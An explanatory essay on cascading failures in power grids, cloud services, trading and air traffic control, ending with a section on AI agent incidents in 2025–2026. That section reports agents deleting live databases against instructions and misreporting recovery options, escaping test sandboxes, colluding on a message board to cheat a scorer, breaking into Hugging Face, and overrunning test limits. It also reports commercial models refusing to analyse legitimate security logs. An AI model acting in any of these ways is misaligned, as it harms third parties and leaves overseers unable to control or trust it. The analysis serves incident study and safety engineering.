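On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland power supply in about 90 seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies no single cause. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high, whereas grid operators had usually worried about voltage being too low.

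Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

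The trouble began half an hour earlier with two periods in which power and voltage oscillated. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how stopping these oscillations led to the next problem. Operators reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France, which left many lines carrying less current. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations stopped, and the voltage rose but stayed within its limits.

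| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across much of the grid. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW over 48 seconds. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 MW within about a second. |
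| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the blackout is complete. |

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they generated less, they absorbed less, which raised the voltage further. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW reduction changed reactive power by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power). The Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars when it disconnected. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at other plants and made them more likely to disconnect too.

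The plants were disconnected by relays meant to protect them when the voltage is high enough to damage equipment, but investigators found that many relays had settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some plants disconnected while the voltage on the transmission grid was still below the Spanish maximum of 435 kilovolts. A relay that trips too early protects its own plant but puts the other plants at greater risk.

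About 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32. The rest could have helped, but operators had to connect it by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Conventional power stations could have reacted automatically, but several absorbed less reactive power than required, and Spain imposed no penalty for this.

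The emergency system didn't help either. When generation fell short, it automatically disconnected customers, as designed. This would have been right in an ordinary shortage, but the customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage. Bialek notes that the blackout would have happened even without this step. In the panel's simulations, more *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, did not keep Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

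Automatic devices disconnected the lines at the French border and kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe. Portugal was on the Spanish side of that border, so the disconnection did not protect it. Portugal's renewable plants help to control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply in the last few seconds. The contrast with Spain supports the panel's emphasis on voltage control, although the two grids differ in other ways.

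Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how engineers restored the supply. They started some power stations without electricity from the grid and imported power from France and Morocco. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions on their own failed, so those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Restarting was harder because phone systems at local grid companies and power stations had failed and engineers could not control much of the solar generation. Portugal had its grid back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain by about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it was meeting 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

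The blackout fits Perrow's idea of a system accident better than most, because many weaknesses interacted to cause it and it spread faster than anyone could respond. But some of those weaknesses were ordinary failures to follow or enforce rules, and the panel found that a 2024 incident in south-east Europe had remarkably similar causes. Better checks of relay settings, a fairly inexpensive form of quality control, might have stopped the cascade early.

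### Overload that outlasts its cause

The Iberian grid collapsed completely and engineers had to restart it. A computer system can instead get stuck running at full speed while doing almost no useful work. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop sustains the overload after the trigger is gone.

Retries are a common cause of failures spreading. If a program sends a request and gets no answer within a set time, it usually sends the request again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A brief disruption makes it slow, the waiting programs all send their requests again, and the load rises to 560. The system now answers too late, so the programs keep retrying even after the original disruption has ended.

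If every request keeps arriving twice, the system can catch up only when new requests fall below 150 a second, about half the load it handled comfortably before. Operators therefore have to turn away traffic or stop the retries, as well as repair the original fault. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

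Retries, like the relays in Spain, protect individual users of a shared system but make the shared problem worse when everyone uses them at once. They normally do no harm, so a test at ordinary load would not reveal the danger.

In 2022, Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, they found that at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* describes such failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. In blackouts too, an uncommon kind of event accounts for much of the damage.

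The problem has continued in later outages. At the messaging company Slack in February 2022, a cache holding copies of frequently used data stopped supplying enough of them. The requests went to the database instead and overloaded it, and the cache needed that database to refill. In early 2025, a networking change at Microsoft's Azure led to surges of repeated requests and an outage of about 50 hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also includes the Amazon outage of October 2025 as an example, which spread to 141 services.

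How many outages count as metastable depends on the definition. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), earlier work defined them by persistent overload, from either extra work or lost capacity, and so could not account for some important incidents that involved no overload. Some long outages are not metastable because the trigger is still present. Cloudflare's network, for example, kept failing in November 2025 mainly because the database kept producing bad files.

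### Sudden price jumps

Stock markets produce many more extreme events than power grids, although most are tiny. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, early version 2012, final version 2013). A jump counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten per trading day across all the shares.

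Johnson and colleagues blamed interactions between trading programs that act faster than people can respond. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) reports that market-wide volatility seemed to increase with the cumulative number of jumps, and suggests that many small fractures might build up to a large crash. This is weak evidence because a cumulative count never falls, so it will correlate with anything else that rose during the same years, which included the 2008 financial crisis.

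In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined the four most volatile months of the period and offered a different explanation. American shares trade on many exchanges at the same time, and the rules protect only the best price on each. An *intermarket sweep order* lets a trader trade immediately on one exchange without waiting for it to check prices elsewhere. A large one can use up the offers on that exchange and push the price far down or up, even though better offers remain on others. Golub and colleagues concluded that these orders and the rules behind them caused the jumps, and that the jumps made shares harder to trade.

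Both explanations could be true, since a sweep order could start a jump that fast trading programs then make worse. Regulators could prevent the first cause by changing the rules for orders, but addressing the second would require limits on the programs or automatic pauses. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares jumps in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, still describes the mechanism as controversial.

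An event that is extreme by one measure need not be a catastrophe. These jumps last a few seconds at most and usually affect one share, unlike the Flash Crash of May 2010. The count also depends on the chosen limits, and would have been smaller with a threshold of 2% instead of 0.8%.

### Gaps in the records

Blackout records miss many events. Hines and colleagues began with 933 reports, some of them duplicates, and left out 207 that had no recorded size. Records for most of 1998 are missing. Hines adds, in a note on *Large Blackouts in North America*, that the great ice storm of that year is absent from the list of the largest blackouts because its size wasn't recorded. The median number of reported blackouts affecting over 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 to 23.5 a year after 1998, but part of the increase probably came from better reporting of small ones. Utilities can hardly hide a very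 large blackout, so records of the largest blackouts are more reliable than the total count.

Investigators of single events have similar difficulties. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the panel had significant trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies, and the panel never established why some plants disconnected. Cloud companies have even more control over what outsiders learn, because they write most of the public accounts of their own outages. The 4 in 15 figure for Amazon covers only major outages, and the proportion among smaller ones may be quite different.

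Even a complete record of failures describes the system as it used to be. Bialek recalls that around 2010 engineers agreed that wind and solar could not supply more than 20–25% of a grid's power without serious problems, but Ireland now allows up to 80%. Decades of European blackouts included no cascade caused by high voltage, and Spain's emergency system was designed for shortages. Share trading also changed, from a mixture of people and machines in 2007 to almost entirely machines in 2021.

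Records of reasonable length also contain few extreme events. To test how much one event could matter, Carreras and colleagues added one hypothetical blackout of 150,000 MW, the whole western grid, to their 22 years of data. Under their preferred assumption about costs, this raised the estimated risk from large blackouts almost fivefold. Planners who rely on past losses will therefore probably underestimate the worst case, and should also estimate the loss if the whole system failed at once. For the western grid, that loss is about five times the largest blackout on record.

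## Four investigated failures in trading, air traffic control and computing

Statistics on many failures show how large they get and how they spread, but investigations of single failures are better for explaining why an operator's checks missed a particular fault, which the statistics rarely show. Four investigations, from share trading, air traffic control, computer security and cloud computing, are detailed enough to show which checks the operator had, why those checks missed the fault, how the damage spread and how people stopped it. They also allow a rough test of whether such failures are unavoidable, by asking whether a practice that was already common would have prevented each one.

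### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One morning in 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and in about 45 minutes it built up positions that cost the firm over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated and traced the problem back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in the settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

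The software was an order router that filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

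From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

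Installing the code in stages did not reveal the problem, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the exchange's programme began.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had few checks on the orders it sent out. One control capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, as these had been. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing stopped the trading when the account exceeded it, and the positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

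From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not normally read them.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting to the previous version is a standard response when trouble follows a change, but orders were still arriving with the flag, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

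Knight could easily have prevented the loss. The SEC names three measures that could have worked: having a second person check the installation, retesting Power Peg in 2005, and reading the emails. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the problem even if nobody knew about Power Peg. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much.

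Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. A rule already required brokers to have controls against such orders, and Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

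### British air traffic control, 28 August 2023

At 8:32 on a public holiday, one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, a computer at the Swanwick control centre received a valid flight plan for a journey from Los Angeles to Paris. Within about 20 seconds, the plan had stopped both the main system for processing flight plans and its backup. An independent panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, explains the failure in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

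Airlines describe a route as a list of named waypoints, and Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, adds more waypoints. The software at Swanwick has to work out where each flight enters and leaves British airspace. It found the entry point correctly, then looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original list. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The software matched this to the DVL in the original list, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. This put the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry, and the software shut down to avoid sending incorrect data to air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software on separate hardware, received the same plan and also shut down.

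Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800. The control system held four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed course or departure time. Eurocontrol limited traffic in British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and to 30 an hour by 13:00. The software's shutdown was safe as far as collisions were concerned, and no safety incidents resulted. But the shutdown led to cancelled or delayed flights for over 700,000 passengers, and the panel put the total cost at £75–100 million.

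Recovery took six hours, mostly because the software received the same plan and shut down again every time engineers restarted it. The message system that passed plans to Swanwick kept each one until it received confirmation that processing was complete. An engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and did not reach the site until 11:47, and the full restart failed too.

At 12:39 the engineers called the software's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft. Within 20 minutes the supplier had them move the waiting messages into a separate queue, which isolated the bad plan, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27, 108 minutes after the call. If they had called the supplier at 9:06, when they first rang the engineer at home, a recovery of the same length would have ended just before the first flight restrictions. It would probably have taken somewhat longer, because by 12:39 they had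 already ruled out several causes. After an earlier British failure in December 2014, engineers from the company that built the system took part in the recovery, and The Conversation's *Air traffic control failure shows we need a better approach to programming* gives this as one reason the recovery was fast.

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over Britain, argued in its own investigation that it could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. Six unusual conditions had to occur together, and the system had processed over 15 million plans without encountering them. Before installing the version in use that day, NATS tested it on over 400,000 flight plans, including some with other kinds of duplicate waypoint.

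NATS is right that this kind of testing was unlikely to find the fault. If such a plan occurs once in 15 million, the chance that 400,000 typical plans include one is under 3%. By the rule of three, NATS would have needed to test 45 million plans for a 95% chance of including one.

NATS's design guide had described how the software should handle this situation, but the supplier left the step out of the code by mistake. A test written for that step would have found the omission before such a plan turned up. Nobody wrote one, perhaps because NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement.

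In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the problem plan through the original 2018 version of the software, which handled it without failing. That version lacked the same step, but it had another check that recognised an impossible route and passed the plan to staff while continuing with the rest. The supplier left this check out when it rewrote the code in 2021. NATS had told the panel that setting aside a single plan was not practical because the software could not tell whether the fault lay in one plan or many. That argument is weak, at least for this fault, because the 2018 version did set the plan aside.

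The panel thought the system should have isolated the flight plan. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received data that had just stopped the main system. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but considered this too expensive for flight plans. Keeping qualified engineers on site at all hours may also have been too expensive. NATS estimated that it would cost £11.5–16.9 million a year, or £58–85 million over the five years the system had been running, which is roughly the cost of the failure. The panel asked NATS to consider extra cover for busy periods only.

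### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error stops the whole machine. According to The Hacker News (2024), a faulty configuration file from the company crashed millions of Windows devices around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not need to look up a value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released the first rule that required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went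 past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several layers of checking. Its automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. A stress test in March used a rule that matched any value. A separate program, the validator, examined each new file before release, but it was built on the assumption that there would be 21 values, as the definition specified. Microsoft's certification covered each version of the software with the configuration files that existed at the time, so it could not cover a file written months later. None of these layers tested a specific value in the 21st field on the real program, although they looked independent.

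Earlier success in use was misleading for the same reason. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists previous releases of the same type of rule among the company's reasons for trusting the new one. All four previous releases had worked without trouble, and all had a wildcard in the last field.

The damage spread because CrowdStrike sent these configuration files to customers without a staged release. It released new versions of the software itself in stages, first on its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company classed configuration files as data, not code, and wanted them to arrive quickly to protect customers against new kinds of attack. A delay of an hour or so would have reduced that benefit only slightly.

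CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Machines that already had the file could crash again on restarting, because the software stores its files on disk and loads early when a computer starts. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Programmers have known for decades to check the length of a list before reading from it. On the day of the crash, CrowdStrike wrote a check that compares the number of fields with the number of values whenever it builds the software, and within a week it added the length check too. If it had released the file in stages, most customers would never have received it, though the fault would have remained. Other companies did not necessarily learn from this, as Cloudflare's outage 16 months later had a similar cause.

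### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find the address of DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the company's northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services store their own data in DynamoDB, and Amazon reported that its shopping site was also affected. Engineers restored the address in about two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours.

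DynamoDB runs on a large and changing set of machines, so software has to keep updating the records that tell other programs where to connect. One component, the planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three others, the updaters, put the latest list into effect. They work independently in separate groups of data centres so that the loss of one does not stop the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains how two of them interfered with each other:

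1. The first updater checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile, the planner wrote many newer lists, and the second updater quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first updater reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second updater began its routine clean-up and deleted the old list because it was many versions behind. That list was now in use, so the address had no machines behind it.

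The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the updaters could change, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. It could happen only because the system had redundant updaters. This fits Sagan's warning that backups can cause accidents, although a single updater would have had other weaknesses.

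At 2:25 a.m. the address was back, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers had been unable to check on them for over two and a half hours. It now had to renew contact with a huge number of them at once. This took so long that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue, a metastable failure for which AWS had no established procedure. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted parts of the system, which recovered by 5:28.

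Customers could then start new virtual servers, but many of these could not communicate because of a backlog of network settings. This disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines. Their automatic health checks tested new servers before the settings had arrived, took healthy equipment out of service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered another safeguard that removed more capacity. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 and ended this part of the outage at 9:36 by switching off that safeguard.

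Separation into regions limited the damage. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and virtual servers already running in Virginia kept working. But users of one AWS database product could not log in by a common method in any region, because a defect made that method depend on Virginia. The support centre moved to another region as planned but then blocked legitimate users, because a system it used to check their accounts was returning wrong data and the designers had prepared only for that system failing to respond.

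Rechecking the list's age at the moment of applying it would have prevented the race, as would a rule against deleting a list in use. Both are standard precautions, but the fault was harder to find than Knight's or CrowdStrike's because it depended on an unusual delay at a particular moment. Tools that search possible orders of events can find such faults if engineers describe the system accurately enough.

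The slow recovery should have been less of a surprise. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that also spread to services that depend on DynamoDB. After the later failure, AWS switched off the address updaters worldwide until it had fixed the race condition. It was already testing its server management at large scale, and it has now promised to test the recovery process as well. It also plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

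### Were they avoidable?

Missing precautions are easy to name in hindsight, so the evidence that a failure was avoidable is stronger if the organisation already used the precaution elsewhere or had written it down.

| Failure | Time until the original fault stopped | Missing precaution | Evidence that the organisation already knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Second check of the installation, automatic cut-off | Other groups had written procedures, and one had a cut-off |
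| British air traffic control | 5 hours 55 minutes | Test of the missing step, isolation of the bad plan | The step was in the design guide, and the 2018 software isolated the plan |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Length check, staged release | CrowdStrike released its software in stages |
| AWS | 2 hours 37 minutes | Second check of the list's age, recovery procedure | The updaters checked the age once |

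By this test, ordinary good practice would have prevented Knight's failure and kept CrowdStrike's small. Neither is strong evidence that catastrophic failures are unavoidable, although both companies ran complex systems and the damage spread faster than people could react. Perrow would probably have called them component failures with bad management.

The British failure is less clear. Nobody could have been expected to predict that particular flight plan, but the operator did not need to. Software that set aside any plan it could not process would have coped with this one and with others nobody had thought of. The six rare conditions NATS cites explain why tests missed the fault, but not why one bad plan could stop all the others.

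The AWS outage is the best candidate for a system accident. The updaters, the clean-up process and the health checks each worked roughly as designed, and the harm came from their timing and interactions. Better engineering might have prevented the race condition and would probably have shortened the recovery. It is much less certain that engineers could have found every such interaction in advance, and the remedies AWS listed mainly address those that occurred.

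Even if each of these failures was avoidable, an organisation cannot necessarily avoid them all. Suppose that a company makes 1,000 changes to its software each year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone skips a precaution that turns out to matter. The company has a 63% chance of at least one such failure that year. If one occurs, investigators will correctly find that a simple check would have prevented it. CrowdStrike's experience fits this pattern to some extent. When it applied its new count to all its other rule types, it found no other mismatch, so the programmers had got the number right everywhere else.

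This is a weaker kind of unavoidability than Perrow's, and companies can do more about it. They can automate the precaution so that nobody has to remember it, as CrowdStrike did with its count. They can also limit the damage when a precaution fails. An automatic cut-off at Knight would have worked equally well against the test-data accident and the missing code.

The sources have their own biases. The SEC was showing that Knight had broken a rule, so it had reason to stress what the firm had failed to do. NATS faced angry airlines, so it had reason to stress how rare the circumstances were. CrowdStrike and AWS wrote the accounts of their own failures. The NATS failure has both a company report and an independent review, which disagree about whether the design was reasonable.

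A more serious problem is that these cases are famous because the damage was large. AWS commits to publishing a report only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers. Other brokers may have installed code without a second check for years and lost nothing, and CrowdStrike's validator may have stopped many bad files before it passed this one. Estimating how often a missing precaution leads to disaster, or what share of serious faults ordinary checks catch, would require a sample that included harmless faults and faults caught in time, and companies rarely publish either kind.

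## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself, unlike software such as Knight's order router, which only carries out instructions that someone wrote. Since 2025, agents have deleted live data, caused private data to be exposed and broken into other companies' computers.

### Coding agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically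 separate live databases from those used in development.

Lemkin's ban on changes was an instruction that nothing in the system enforced. Separate databases are better protection because they work even when an agent ignores instructions. The false advice about recovery could have made the loss permanent, so operators shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them how to repair it.

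The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI coding tool had caused a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let the tool, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

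As Amazon says, narrower permissions would have prevented the disruption. But an engineer working by hand would have had to decide to delete the environment, whereas here the engineers had apparently left that decision to the tool. An agent's permissions therefore have to be safe even for the worst action it might take, which may have little to do with its task.

An AI agent can cause an incident even when a person carries out the action. In a case reported in March 2026, an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee followed it. According to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident*, this gave engineers about two hours of access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

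### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began as a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a server that supplied them with software. They then used leaked credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

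According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

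METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers without solving the tasks, but a published description of the test led them to believe that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

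The belief was wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 198 (93%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
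|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the software server | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
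| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

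OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

OpenAI also needed ten days from the alert to find all the models still running, even though it controlled the machines and wanted the models off. It blocked the test on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that everything running on that family of models had shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

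An intrusion at Hugging Face spread over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected it. But when staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 events, the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. It advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

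OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the run continue.

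OpenAI has since addressed that problem too. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill introduced after the disclosure.

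### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

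Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the search. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

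Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the model changed the other company's internal systems. All four Anthropic incidents and Meta's therefore involved the same testing company. This resembles common-cause failure, since a shared supplier's mistakes can affect both competitors.

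In another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, which was then the institute's standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's own search found such behaviour in about one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection, but they show that a low overall rate can mislead when the dangerous condition is rare.

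### System accidents or poor access control?

Some features of the OpenAI incident fit Perrow's idea of a system accident. In its technical report, OpenAI described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents combined. The message board also connected test runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents added connections after the designers had finished, whereas Perrow treated complexity as something designers build into a system. An assessment based on the system's plans would therefore have underestimated how complex it became.

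Tight coupling is harder to find in this incident. The Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, whereas OpenAI had about six weeks between the first observations in late May and the intrusion. Staff investigated twice and could have ended the tests both times. The agents worked quickly once they were out, but slow communication between people accounts for most of the lost time. Leveson's approach fits this part of the incident better, because people knew that agents were reaching the internet, but the information did not get to those who could have enforced the rule.

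Neither theory deals much with parts that look for ways around a repair. At Swanwick, the faulty software failed on the same flight plan every time, and isolating the plan ended the problem. When OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, the agents found another within days. Forlini reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but this is little reassurance, because an agent can drop whatever fails and build on the rest. Agents can also influence one another, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board.

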